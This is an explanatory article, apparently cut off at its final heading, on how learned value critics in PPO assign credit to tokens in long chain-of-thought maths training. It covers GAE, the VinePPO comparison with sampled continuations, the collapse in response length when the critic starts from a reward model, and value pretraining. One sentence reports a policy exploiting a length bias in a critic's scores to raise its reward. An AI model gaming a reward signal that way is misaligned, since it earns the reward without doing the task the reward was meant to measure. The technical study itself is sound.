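# Learned value critics in PPO on long chains of thought: how they fail and how they are repaired

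## How PPO uses a critic to assign credit to tokens

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) is a reinforcement-learning algorithm that lets a system act, scores the result, and makes the actions that led to good results more likely. Researchers at OpenAI published it in 2017 for simulated robots and video games. It later became a standard way to train large language models, first on human preferences and then on problems with checkable answers, such as competition mathematics. PPO usually trains two networks together. The policy, or actor, is the language model. The critic, or value model, reads a prompt and a partial response and predicts how much reward the finished response will earn.

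PPO uses a critic to help with credit assignment, which means working out how much each token (a word or piece of a word) contributed to the result. A model may write ten thousand tokens of reasoning, called a chain of thought, before it answers, and a checker then returns a single score. Some of those tokens helped, some hurt, and probably most made no difference, but the score doesn't distinguish between them. A good critic could, because its prediction of the score should rise after a useful step and fall after a mistake. Whether real critics do this, or mainly provide a reasonable baseline for the whole response, is a separate and harder question.

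### Text as a sequence of decisions

In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) treat text generation as a token-level Markov decision process, the usual formal model of step-by-step choice. Let $x$ be the prompt and $y_1,\dots,y_T$ the tokens of the response. The state $s_t$ is the prompt plus the first $t-1$ tokens of the response. The action is the next token $y_t$, which the policy picks with probability $\pi_\theta(y_t\mid s_t)$. The next state is $s_t$ with $y_t$ added to the end, so the current state and action fully determine it. The process stops at an end-of-sequence token, and the only reward is a terminal reward $R$ given at that point. In the simplest version, $R$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

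When PPO trains on human preferences instead, a reward model supplies $R$. This network scores whole responses roughly as human raters would. A small penalty at each token keeps the policy close to where it started.

Reinforcement learning often shrinks later rewards by a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1, but language-model training normally sets $\gamma=1$. The return (the total reward still to come) is then the same number $R$ at every token, as Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024) note in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*.

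### Value, advantage and GAE

PPO belongs to the policy-gradient methods, which nudge the log-probability of each sampled token up or down in proportion to a weight $\hat A_t$:

$$\hat g=\hat{\mathbb E}_t\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid s_t)\,\hat A_t\big]$$

Using $R$ itself as the weight would give the right gradient on average, but the estimate would be very noisy. Subtracting from $R$ a baseline that depends only on the state leaves the average gradient unchanged and can remove much of the noise.

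The natural baseline is the state value, the expected final reward if the current policy carries on from this point:

$$V^\pi(s_t)=\mathbb E\,[R\mid s_t]$$

With rewards of 0 and 1 this is the probability of ending up with a correct answer. The advantage compares one token with the policy's average choice. If $Q^\pi(s_t,y_t)$ is the expected reward after writing $y_t$, then

$$A^\pi(s_t,y_t)=Q^\pi(s_t,y_t)-V^\pi(s_t)$$

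A positive advantage means the token was better than what the policy usually produces at that point. *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (Schulman, Moritz and colleagues, 2015) points out that weighting by the advantage gives the policy gradient estimate almost the lowest possible variance.

In text generation, the current state and token determine the next state, and no reward arrives before the end, so $Q^\pi(s_t,y_t)$ equals $V^\pi(s_{t+1})$. A token's advantage is therefore the change it makes in the probability of success. Over a response, these changes sum to $R-V^\pi(s_1)$, the difference between the outcome and the expected outcome given the prompt, so token-level credit divides that difference among the tokens.

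Nobody knows the true values, so PPO puts the critic's predictions $V_\phi$ in their place. The basic quantity is the temporal-difference error,

$$\delta_t=r_t+\gamma V_\phi(s_{t+1})-V_\phi(s_t)$$

where $r_t$ is zero until the last token and $R$ there, and the value after the end is zero. It measures how far the critic's forecast moved across one token. Generalized advantage estimation (GAE) adds up these errors with shrinking weights:

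$$\hat A_t=\sum_{l=0}^{T-t}(\gamma\lambda)^l\,\delta_{t+l}$$

The parameter $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the estimate gives to later steps. At $\lambda=0$ the estimate is just $\delta_t$, which uses the critic's next prediction in place of all later reward. At $\lambda=1$, with $\gamma=1$, the intermediate predictions cancel and the estimate is $R-V_\phi(s_t)$, the observed outcome minus the critic's prediction. Using the critic's later predictions in place of observed reward is called bootstrapping, and a lower $\lambda$ means more of it. Schulman and colleagues showed in 2015 that $\lambda=1$ adds no bias however inaccurate the critic is, but has high variance, while $\lambda<1$ adds bias only if the critic is inaccurate.

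### A four-token example

Suppose the policy writes four tokens and gets the answer wrong, so $R=0$. The critic predicts 0.5 from the prompt, 0.6 after the first token, and 0.1 after the second and third.

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critic's value before the token | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Advantage, λ = 1 | −0.5 | −0.6 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Advantage, λ = 0.95 | −0.46 | −0.59 | −0.095 | −0.1 |
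| Advantage, λ = 0 | +0.1 | −0.5 | 0 | −0.1 |

With $\lambda=1$, every token gets a negative weight. The first token improved the odds of success, yet its penalty is nearly as large as that of the second token, which sharply reduced them. Averaging over many responses corrects this. If the critic's estimates are correct, 60% of the responses that begin with this first token succeed, so its weight averages 0.6 − 0.5 = +0.1. But a single response gives it a weight of either +0.5 or −0.5, with a standard deviation about five times that average, so it would take about two dozen such responses to bring the standard error down to 0.1.

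With $\lambda=0$, one response is enough to show which token was bad. The first token gets +0.1, the second gets −0.5, the third gets 0, and the last gets −0.1 for losing the small remaining chance of success.

The second token stands out only because the critic's values are correct. If the true values stayed the same but the critic's prediction fell one token late, giving 0.5, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.1, the $\lambda=0$ advantages would be +0.1, 0, −0.5 and −0.1. Training would then discourage the harmless third token and leave the second alone. More data with the same critic would repeat the mistake. If the critic instead outputs 0.5 everywhere, only the last token receives any signal at $\lambda=0$. At $\lambda=1$ all four tokens receive −0.5. This is a usable update, but the critic serves only as a prompt-level baseline, an estimate of how hard the prompt is, and provides no token-level credit.

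The usual setting of $\lambda=0.95$ behaves much like $\lambda=1$ on a response this short, but very differently from it on a response of thousands of tokens.

### How the critic learns

The critic learns by regression. After the policy has written a batch of responses, training adjusts the critic to reduce the squared error

$$L(\phi)=\tfrac12\,\hat{\mathbb E}_t\big[(V_\phi(s_t)-\hat V_t)^2\big]$$

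The target $\hat V_t$ can be the Monte Carlo return, here the reward $R$ that the response received. With this target, a critic with enough data and capacity would converge to the expected reward, which PPO uses the critic to estimate, because the mean minimizes squared error. The target can also be bootstrapped by adding the GAE advantage to the critic's old prediction. In 2015 Schulman and colleagues tried both targets on control tasks and noticed no difference in performance.

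*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) gave the critic its own parameters because updates to a shared network could partly destroy the pretrained policy early in training. The critic is therefore a second large network.

A common check on the critic is its explained variance, the share of the variation in observed returns that its predictions account for:

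$$\mathrm{EV}=1-\frac{\mathrm{Var}(R-V_\phi)}{\mathrm{Var}(R)}$$

An explained variance of 1 means perfect prediction, and zero or below means that the critic does no better than a constant. Yuan and colleagues monitor it, along with the loss, to decide when a critic has converged. But a critic can have a high explained variance without assigning any credit to individual tokens. If the policy solves half the prompts 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time, a critic that predicts the right success rate for each kind of prompt, and never changes its prediction during a response, has an explained variance of 0.64.

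### The clipped objective

With the advantages in hand, PPO updates the policy. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, wanted to take several optimization steps on each batch without letting the policy run too far from the one that had produced the data. Their objective uses the ratio of new to old probability for each token, $\rho_t(\theta)=\pi_\theta(y_t\mid s_t)/\pi_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(y_t\mid s_t)$:

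$$L^{\text{CLIP}}(\theta)=\hat{\mathbb E}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t\hat A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_t\big)\Big]$$

With $\epsilon=0.2$ and a token that had probability 0.5, the objective gains nothing from raising the probability above 0.6 if the advantage is positive, or from lowering it below 0.4 if the advantage is negative. Because of the minimum, clipping does not reduce the penalty when the ratio has moved in the wrong direction, so the objective can still move it back. On seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy got 0 and the best run got 1, the method averaged 0.82 with clipping at 0.2 and −0.39 without clipping.

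The sign of the advantage determines the direction of a PPO update, and clipping only limits its size. If the critic gets the sign wrong, PPO will move the policy in the wrong direction.

### Where the usual settings came from

When researchers applied PPO to language models, they usually set $\lambda=0.95$ and initialized the critic as a copy of the reward model.

In 2017, Schulman and colleagues listed hyperparameters for the MuJoCo and Roboschool robot simulators and for Atari games, all with $\lambda=0.95$ and $\gamma=0.99$. Earlier GAE experiments on pole balancing and walking had worked best with $\lambda$ between roughly 0.9 and 0.99. A walking robot collects reward at every time step, and over a long episode those rewards add up to a noisy total, so reducing the variance helps. Yuan and colleagues observe that a single reward for a whole response does not accumulate in this way, which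 makes it doubtful that the critic's training targets need the same variance reduction.

Stiennon and colleagues used both settings in 2020, with $\gamma=1$, to train models that summarized Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens. Starting the critic from the reward model is appealing because both networks take text as input and output a score. The paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), also started the critic this way, as did *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024). The InstructGPT team found that training a reward model with 175 billion parameters could be unstable, which made it less suitable as a critic, so they used one with 6 billion.

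The reward model also differs from a critic in that its training applies the loss only at the last token, so its outputs at earlier tokens are meaningless. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024) openly reproduced the summarization work, kept both settings, and credited the warm start with better early gradients. It also reports a reward model's output at each token of a summary. In one summary, the output went from −4.87 at the first token to 0.65 at the last, and scores before the end were almost always negative. A critic copied from a reward model starts with these meaningless values as its forecasts. PPO still worked with this initialization on summaries of about 50 tokens, but Yuan and colleagues found that on long chains of thought it made responses shrink and accuracy fall.

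### Thousands of states, one outcome

Longer responses make the critic's task harder, however it is initialized. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment, puts typical responses at about 500 tokens for school-level problems and at 10,000 to more than 30,000 for hard competition mathematics. A 20,000-token response gives the critic 20,000 states to learn from, but they all carry the same label. If the answer was wrong, the target is 0 for every state, even those in a good opening before the first mistake. Because the states share one label, they are statistically much closer to one observation than to 20,000.

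The critic can learn to locate an error in a response only by comparing responses, but two long responses to the same prompt share no states beyond their opening words. It therefore has to generalize from similar-looking reasoning elsewhere. Differences in difficulty between prompts are much easier to learn, and learning them alone already reduces its training loss.

A direct way to estimate a state's true value is to stop at that point, let the policy write many continuations, and average their rewards. This average, called the Monte Carlo value, takes a lot of compute to obtain. At a true value of 0.5, a hundred continuations still leave a standard error of 0.05, and each may run to thousands of tokens, for one state out of 20,000. Zhang therefore classes critics as proxies for credit unless someone has calibrated them against continuations or interventions of this kind.

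### Training without a critic

The other response is to drop the critic. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) on two grounds: a critic about as large as the policy costs a lot of memory and computation, and a reward on the last token alone makes it hard to train a critic that is accurate at every token. GRPO samples a group of $G$ responses to the same prompt and compares each reward with the group's:

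$$\hat A_{i,t}=\frac{R_i-\mathrm{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

The right-hand side does not depend on $t$, so every token of response $i$ gets the same advantage. If the four-token response above came from a group in which half the answers were correct, each of its tokens would get −1, including the helpful first one. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 responses per question, each of at most 1,024 tokens.

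*DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, adapted GRPO to long chains of thought, with 16 responses per prompt and up to 20,480 tokens each. It keeps GRPO's advantage but raises the upper clipping bound from 0.2 to 0.28, so that the probability of rare tokens can increase more. It weights all tokens in the batch equally, whereas GRPO averages the loss within each response first, which gives tokens in long responses less weight. It also applies a graded penalty to overlong answers and discards prompts on which all the responses are right or all are wrong, since the advantage there is zero and the group provides no training signal. Starting from the Qwen2.5-32B base model, plain GRPO reached 30% on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination and DAPO reached 50%.

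These results are strong evidence that long-chain training can succeed without token-level credit, but it takes more samples. Critic-free methods need a group of responses to compute a baseline for one prompt, and they separate good tokens from bad only by averaging over many responses, as PPO does at $\lambda=1$ with a flat critic. *DeepSeekMath* also tried a variant that scores each reasoning step, so that advantages differ along the response, but it needs another trained model to do the scoring. Yuan and colleagues argue for keeping the critic because token-level feedback could help PPO achieve better results on tasks that demand a lot of exploration, but this assumes that the critic's values change at the right tokens.

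## VinePPO tests PPO critics against sampled continuations (October 2024)

Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), a group based mainly at Mila and McGill University in Montreal, published the first direct test of that assumption in *VinePPO*. In reinforcement-learning theory, credit assignment is essential when rewards arrive late, yet critic-free methods such as GRPO train good models without token-level credit. Credit assignment may matter less for language models than the theory suggests, or PPO's critic may assign credit so badly that removing it does little harm. To find out, the group compared a critic's predictions with Monte Carlo values, then trained models with Monte Carlo values in place of the critic.

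### Restarting from the middle of a response

Most reinforcement-learning environments can't be reset to the middle of an episode. TRPO, the 2015 forerunner of PPO, had a "vine" variant that estimated the values of intermediate states by branching off from them, so it only worked in environments that allowed such resets. Text generation can always be restarted from an intermediate state by feeding the partial response back into the policy.

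VinePPO first splits a response into reasoning steps, using simple rules such as line breaks. At each boundary it estimates the Monte Carlo value from $K$ continuations $\eta_1,\dots,\eta_K$:

$$\hat V_{\text{MC}}(s)=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}R(\eta_k)$$

Every token in a step gets the same advantage, which is the change in value across the step. This is GAE with $\lambda=0$, computed over steps instead of tokens. The policy trains on the original response but not on the continuations, which serve only to estimate values.

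In one of the paper's examples, the problem is to find $a/b$, given that $(2-7i)(a+bi)$ is purely imaginary. From the prompt alone, the policy solved the problem about 40% of the time. After it stated in its opening line that it would expand the left-hand side, its success rate was still 40%. Once it had written out the expansion, it succeeded every time. The expansion therefore has an advantage of +0.6, and the other four steps have an advantage of 0. Most steps in a sample of responses to competition problems likewise had an advantage at or near zero.

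These values are estimates. With rewards of 0 and 1 and a true value of $p$, the standard error is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/K}$:

| Continuations | True value 0.5 | True value 0.9 | True value 0 or 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 9 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 256 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0 |

Kazemnejad and colleagues used 9 continuations per state for training and 256 to check the critic. An advantage is the difference between two value estimates, so with 9 continuations its standard error is about 0.24 when the chance of success is near 0.5. That is small enough to detect a step like the expansion above, but not one that raises the chance of success from 0.45 to 0.55. Reducing the standard error to 0.05 would take about 200 continuations at each end of the step. The estimates are unbiased for any $K$, so their errors average out over many responses.

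Re-feeding text adds some noise. As a model generates, it caches its internal results for earlier tokens. Re-feeding the text recomputes them in a different order, which changes the rounding and can change a later token choice. Matteson (2026), in *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying*, estimated the credit of single tokens by swapping in the model's second choice and comparing the outcomes of the continuations. In the main experiment, two identical runs from the original cache gave different signs for a token's credit (positive, zero or negative) in 15% of the cases with a measurable effect. Runs from re-fed text differed from the original in 34%. Few of these changes were reversals from positive to negative, and the average shift was indistinguishable from zero. The differences disappeared when the inference software used routines whose rounding doesn't depend on how requests are batched.

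Matteson, who also develops a tool for saving a model's exact state, tested only grade-school problems and only tokens where the model had nearly chosen something else. On this evidence, averages over many states, like most of the results below, are largely reliable. Judging a single step from a few continuations is much less reliable. Zhang recommends that studies of this kind repeat nominally identical runs to measure how much the results vary.

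### What the critic got wrong

The experiments used two language models pretrained on mathematical text, RhoMath (1.1 billion parameters) and DeepSeekMath (7 billion). The problems came from two datasets, GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and MATH (competition problems). Each model was first fine-tuned on the training solutions. The reward was 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise.

Kazemnejad and colleagues searched over PPO's settings, including $\lambda$, the batch size and the penalty for drifting from the starting model, to avoid getting a bad critic through careless training. The resulting critics looked good by the usual standard, with an explained variance between 0.7 and 0.9, though here it was measured against Monte Carlo values instead of single observed returns.

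The more detailed checks used the larger model on MATH, with 256 continuations at each step as the reference. The critic's mean absolute error was 0.11, and it often gave high values to states from which the policy almost always failed, or low values to states from which the policy almost always succeeded. Estimates from 9 continuations had an error of 0.03, far below the 0.17 in the table, because most states had true values close to 0 or 1, where sampling is nearly exact. The share of the critic's predictions within 0.05 of the reference started low and rose to 65% over training, while the share for the sampled estimates stayed between 70% and 90%.

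The paper also plots the baselines of critic-free methods, which implicitly assign the same value to every state in a response. GRPO's baseline, the group's average reward, had an error of 0.15. RLOO's baseline, which leaves the response's own reward out of the average, had an error of 0.18. The critic was slightly more accurate than either. It is unclear how much of that advantage came from using the reasoning in the response, since an average over eight responses is a noisy estimate even of the prompt's difficulty.

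The critic's error also grew along the response. Late in training it ranged from roughly 0.06 to 0.10 and was highest towards the end, while the error of the sampled values fell towards zero as the policy settled on an answer. A critic that tracked the reasoning should become more accurate along the response, because the outcome should get easier to predict as the answer takes shape. Kazemnejad and colleagues suspect that the critic relies on memory, which works better for early steps because they resemble steps in the training data, while later steps are more varied. Guo, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Segment Policy Optimization*, add that each prompt is almost its own environment, and that a critic is trained on perhaps eight responses from it.

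A critic whose prediction stayed at its initial estimate for the prompt would show the same pattern, because true values move towards 0 or 1. Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) later measured this kind of flat prediction on a newer model in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*.

The ranking test matters most for credit assignment, because a critic could get every value wrong and still rank the steps correctly. The researchers sampled five next steps from the same state and checked whether the critic gave its highest value to the step with the highest Monte Carlo value. The critic's accuracy stayed near the 20% expected from guessing for most of training and improved only slightly.

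This is compatible with an explained variance of 0.7 to 0.9, which a critic can reach largely by telling easy problems from hard ones and recognizing attempts whose outcome is already decided. Five continuations of the same paragraph differ much less in value.

The test is probably a little harsh. Most steps barely change the chance of success, so many sets of five must contain near-ties, where the "best" step depends partly on sampling noise and no critic could reliably pick it. Sampled values did much better on the same test, but they had an advantage because the reference values come from the same procedure with more continuations. Still, the critic didn't beat guessing by a clear margin, as I would expect it to if it could usefully distinguish the steps that matter.

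### Replacing the critic with sampled values

If poor credit assignment was holding PPO back, training with more accurate value estimates should produce a better model. VinePPO kept PPO's settings and changed only how it computed advantages. Every method trained on 64 responses per question, eight at a time. The table gives the percentage of test problems solved in one attempt.

| | RhoMath 1.1B, GSM8K | RhoMath 1.1B, MATH | DeepSeekMath 7B, GSM8K | DeepSeekMath 7B, MATH |
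|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 40.3 | 15.5 | 69.6 | 32.8 |
| RLOO | 44.5 | 17.3 | 75.3 | 36.8 |
| GRPO | 44.6 | 17.8 | 74.8 | 36.4 |
| PPO | 50.1 | 18.1 | 78.9 | 42.8 |
| VinePPO | 53.4 | 23.0 | 80.1 | 46.0 |

VinePPO did best in all four settings, beating PPO by 1.2 to 4.9 points. Each model gained more on the harder problems. VinePPO also beat two methods outside this family, one that repeatedly fine-tunes on the model's own correct answers and one that learns from pairs of right and wrong answers.

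Replacing the critic with sampled continuations changed more than the accuracy of the values, since VinePPO also works in steps instead of tokens and skips steps with zero advantage. A second experiment isolates the effect of value accuracy by varying only the number of continuations. RhoMath's accuracy on MATH was 19.9% with one continuation per state, 21.2% with three and 23.0% with nine. On GSM8K it was 50.1%, 51.9% and 53.4%. More accurate values gave better models, which is the paper's best evidence that credit assignment matters.

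With a single continuation, each value estimate is either 0 or 1 and therefore very noisy, yet VinePPO matched PPO on GSM8K and beat it on MATH. Averaging over many responses reduces this sampling noise but doesn't remove a critic's systematic errors.

PPO beat GRPO even though its critic could barely rank steps. On MATH, the margin was 6.4 points with the larger model but only 0.3 with the smaller one, and on GSM8K it was 4 to 5.5 points. The critic was clearly of some use. It may have supplied a steadier baseline than an average over eight responses, or caught the occasional large swing in value even though it missed the small ones. Tuning may also account for part of the gap, because GRPO and RLOO used settings chosen for PPO, with some further adjustment to keep them stable.

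PPO was also less stable than VinePPO when responses were more varied. In runs with the larger model on MATH, VinePPO learned faster at higher sampling temperatures, which make the policy's choices more random. PPO did not, and it diverged at a temperature of 1.0. One would expect this if the critic has trouble with unfamiliar reasoning.

### The cost of sampling

VinePPO has no critic network, which saves 112 GB of GPU memory for a 7-billion-parameter model, but it has to generate far more text. On MATH, an average training step took 583 seconds against PPO's 312 with the larger model, and 380 against 80 with the smaller one. VinePPO still matched PPO's best accuracy sooner, in 2.8 times fewer steps and 1.5 times less time with the larger model, and in 9 times fewer steps and 3 times less time with the smaller one. The average step times imply a speed-up closer to 2 for the smaller model,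 so the threefold figure is best treated as approximate. On GSM8K, where responses are short, the larger model's training steps were faster with VinePPO than with PPO.

Each method was given 64 responses per question, but that count excludes the continuations VinePPO samples. Kazemnejad and colleagues also compared the methods by time on the same hardware, but they didn't test GRPO with groups large enough to match VinePPO's total generation. Larger groups would also have reduced GRPO's noise.

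Longer responses require more sampling because they have more points to restart from and each continuation runs longer. If steps stay the same length, the number of sampled tokens grows with the square of the response length. For a 500-token response with ten 50-token steps, nine continuations per step averaging 250 tokens add up to 22,500 tokens, or 45 times the length of the response. A 20,000-token response with steps of the same size has 400 restart points and continuations averaging 10,000 tokens, which add up to 36 million tokens, or 1,800 times its length. At the group's peak speed of 30,000 tokens per second on eight H100 GPUs, sampling the continuations for this one response would take 20 minutes.

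Using fewer restart points helps but loses detail. Ten steps of 2,000 tokens would bring the ratio back to 45, but all 2,000 tokens in a step would share one advantage. Guo and colleagues look for a better compromise. For short responses, they place the cuts according to where the policy was unsure of its next token, since values are more likely to change there. For longer ones, they arrange the samples as a tree, so that responses share their beginnings and branches from the same point can be compared. With context limits of 2,000 and 4,000 tokens, the tree version beat GRPO by 7 to 11 points on a set of 500 MATH problems. Those limits are well below the 20,000 tokens DAPO allowed. A critic can value all 20,000 states in a single pass over the response, which is a good reason to try to repair it.

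### What short solutions leave open

VinePPO tested small models writing short, direct solutions. In a long chain of thought, the policy may recover from a wrong step by starting again, so the step may not lower the chance of success much. Success could depend mostly on whether the policy detects the error. These experiments couldn't show whether critics do better or worse on this kind of text. The critic's error grew even along short solutions, which is a bad sign, but extending that trend to responses forty times as long would be a guess.

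The experiments also tested critics trained in the usual way, alongside the policy, so they don't show whether a critic could learn to rank steps with more training beforehand or with different training targets.

PPO still trained steadily at the chosen settings and raised the larger model's accuracy on MATH by ten points. A critic that assigns credit badly can evidently still support useful training on short responses, so the breakdown that Yuan and colleagues saw on long ones needs a further explanation.

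## Why responses shrink when the critic starts from a reward model (March 2025)

Yuan and colleagues at ByteDance traced much of the breakdown to the critic's starting point. They trained Qwen2.5-32B, an open model, on past problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) and some hard problems they constructed. Before reinforcement learning, they fine-tuned it on a few dozen examples that put the reasoning between a pair of tags and the answer after them. They ran PPO with the usual settings, including $\lambda=0.95$ and a critic copied from a reward model. As soon as PPO started, accuracy on held-out AIME problems fell and responses became much shorter. With a context limit of 8,000 tokens, PPO reached 5.6%, while GRPO reached 35.8%.

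The reward gave the policy no obvious reason to write shorter responses. A rule-based verifier checked only the final answer and returned 1 if it was right and −1 if it was wrong. Yuan and colleagues had also switched off the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model, so they concluded that the advantages must be pushing the policy toward shorter responses. A context limit can also favor short responses, because a long one may be cut off before it reaches an answer, but runs with a repaired critic had the same limit and didn't collapse.

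### From reward-model scores to advantages

A reward model is trained only on its score at the last token of a response, but its scores at earlier tokens may still follow a pattern. Yuan and colleagues argue that these scores are lowest at the start, where most of the response is still missing, and rise as the response becomes more complete.

When a critic is copied from a reward model, its forecasts tend to rise as the text gets longer, and every rise is a positive temporal-difference error. GAE adds up these errors, so each token gets credit for an improvement it didn't cause. When Yuan and colleagues plotted advantages against token position, earlier tokens had higher advantages. They concluded that this bias made the policy favor early tokens and write shorter responses.

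The March 2025 paper describes the bias as accumulating along the response, but $\lambda=0.95$ limits this accumulation. GAE multiplies the weight on each later error by another 0.95, so the weights add up to at most $1/(1-0.95)=20$. Each token's advantage therefore includes about 20 tokens' worth of the critic's rise, however long the response is.

Suppose a response has 2,000 tokens and the policy gets half its answers right, so the reward averages 0. Suppose the true value is also 0 throughout, so every token's true advantage is 0. The critic's estimate, however, starts at −4 and rises to 0 by the last token. The table shows the average advantage this estimate would produce with $\lambda=0.95$, where $u$ is the fraction of the response already written.

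| Critic's value | First token | Halfway | 90% through | 20 tokens from the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady climb, $-4(1-u)$ | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Steeper early, $-4(1-u)^2$ | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Steeper late, $-4(1-u^2)$ | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.05 |

A steady rise in the critic's scores over a response biases the advantage estimates of all but the last few dozen tokens upward by the same amount. The bias is larger for early tokens only if the scores rise faster early on, so low scores at the start are not enough to explain the profile that Yuan and colleagues measured.

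The scores that Huang and colleagues printed for one short summary have the opposite shape. They fell to about −7 within five tokens, and nearly all of the net rise came over the last four. A critic with scores like these would give the largest advantages to tokens near the end. The scores came from a small reward model, though, and may well behave differently on long reasoning. Averaging by position could also be misleading, because token 500 is near the end of a short response and near the beginning of a long one. A late rise in short responses could therefore produce a high average at early positions.

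### Why the bias would make responses shorter

Higher advantages on early tokens would shorten responses only if the critic's errors favor tokens that lead to an ending over tokens that continue the reasoning. If every possible next token gets the same bonus, the bonus cancels out of the policy gradient over many samples, just as a baseline does. Many PPO implementations also subtract the batch's average advantage, which would remove a uniform bonus entirely.

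In the example, the steadily climbing critic predicts −2 halfway through the response. If the policy keeps reasoning, its next token gets an advantage of about 0.04. If it instead writes a quick guess over 20 tokens and stops, a wrong guess gets a reward of −1, which is almost a point above the critic's prediction. The end-of-sequence token then gets an advantage of 0.96, and the token 20 places earlier gets 0.37. PPO would therefore reinforce a wrong guess more strongly than further reasoning. If the policy had made the same wrong guess after the full 2,000 tokens, where the critic's value is correct, the last token would have received an advantage of −1.

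A critic whose score jumps whenever the text starts to look finished would have a similar effect, because the tokens that wrap up the response would get credit for the jump.

With $\lambda=1$ the incentive disappears. The advantage is the final reward minus the critic's forecast, so the wrong guess gets +1, but continuing gets +2 on average. The critic's error is the same in both cases, so it cancels. This may partly explain why *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (Qi, Zhou and Lee, 2026) found no benefit from training the critic beforehand in a small test whose starting recipe had $\lambda=1$. The test also used only 1,460 problems, all of which the initial model could already solve.

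This account of early stopping is an inference from the GAE formula. Yuan and colleagues measured the advantages by position, without separating tokens that end the reasoning from tokens that continue it. But the account fits a later ByteDance paper. *VAPO* (Yue, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports that when ordinary PPO collapsed, the model answered questions directly, without reasoning.

### How much of the explanation has direct evidence

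Yuan and colleagues measured the critic's values at different positions, the higher advantages of early tokens, and the fall in length and accuracy. They also showed that replacing the initial critic prevented the collapse in length, which is good evidence that the critic was responsible. They inferred that the slope of the advantages, rather than some other fault in the critic, shortened the responses. A more direct test would have been to subtract the average value at each position from the original critic's values and change nothing else.

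The paper also infers that shorter responses caused the loss of accuracy. This is plausible because response length and accuracy fell together, and OpenAI had reported that longer reasoning goes with better performance on hard problems. But a badly wrong critic could also damage the reasoning in ways unrelated to length.

*Unlocking the Critic* (2026) provides some related evidence that a policy can pick up a length preference from a critic. A frozen critic replaced the verifier as the source of reward, and its scores depended partly on length. When the policy trained on the raw scores, it could exploit this bias by making responses either longer or shorter. This setup differs from ordinary PPO, where the verifier supplies the reward and the critic affects only the advantages.

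*Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives another connection between PPO and response length. If the loss is averaged over a response's tokens and $\lambda<1$, PPO favors shorter responses when the reward is positive and longer ones when it is negative. Most early attempts at AIME-level problems in Yuan and colleagues' runs were probably wrong and earned −1, so this effect should have made responses longer and doesn't look like a good explanation of the collapse.

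Earlier researchers had found little wrong with starting the critic from a reward model. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*, Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023) compared it with starting from the fine-tuned language model. The results were similar, and the choice affected only numerical stability early in training. *Tulu 3* (2024), which trained open models on problems with checkable answers, found that a critic copied from a general reward model gave the best score on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. These need only short solutions, so a bias towards finishing may do little damage there, but on an AIME problem the model loses reasoning it needs to find the answer.

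### Pretraining the critic on a fixed policy

Yuan and colleagues' remedy is value pretraining, which trains the critic before the policy starts to change. They keep generating responses from a frozen policy, such as the fine-tuned model from which reinforcement learning will start, and train the critic by regression on the Monte Carlo returns. Once the critic has converged, they save it and load it at the start of later training runs.

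Freezing the policy keeps the true values fixed while the critic learns them. Monte Carlo returns keep the critic's own predictions out of its targets. Bootstrapped targets would train the critic on the reward model's meaningless early scores.

Yuan and colleagues write that pretraining should continue until the value loss and the explained variance are both low enough, and *VAPO* repeats the instruction. This must be a slip, since explained variance rises as the critic improves. It makes sense to watch both, because a critic whose predictions are all three points too low has a large loss, but the constant error doesn't affect its explained variance.

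Zheng, Dou and colleagues had already recommended pretraining the critic until its loss approached zero, as a general way to make PPO more stable. Yuan and colleagues applied this to long reasoning, where the choice of initial critic decided whether training worked. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026) still pretrained the critic for their PPO runs on mathematics when they compared PPO with GRPO in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, and later recipes pool responses from several policies for the pretraining.

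With a pretrained critic, the advantage profile flattened and the output length no longer collapsed. An accurate critic should produce a flat profile, because the true value of a state is the average of the values that follow it, so the average advantage is zero at every position. But a critic that predicts the same number everywhere would also produce a nearly flat profile, except over the last few dozen tokens. The flat profile therefore shows that the positional bias has gone, but it is weak evidence that the critic can tell a useful token from a harmful one.

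### The missing ablation

Yuan and colleagues write that accuracy dropped notably when they removed either value pretraining or the separate values of $\lambda$ for the policy and the critic. Their results table has no row for removing only value pretraining. With pretraining, but with the policy and the critic sharing one value of $\lambda$, accuracy on AIME was 29.4%, compared with 5.6% for ordinary PPO.

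The 24-point difference is the effect of pretraining alone only if both runs used $\lambda=0.95$ throughout. The 29.4% run has the same scores on AIME and GPQA (a set of graduate-level science questions) as another run in which both networks used $\lambda=1$. The two rows may describe the same setting, in which case $\lambda$ changed along with the critic's starting point.

A month later, *VAPO* reported the missing comparison. Removing value pretraining while keeping the method's other changes cut the AIME score from 60 to 11, with the same collapse as in ordinary PPO.

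### What the critic learns during pretraining

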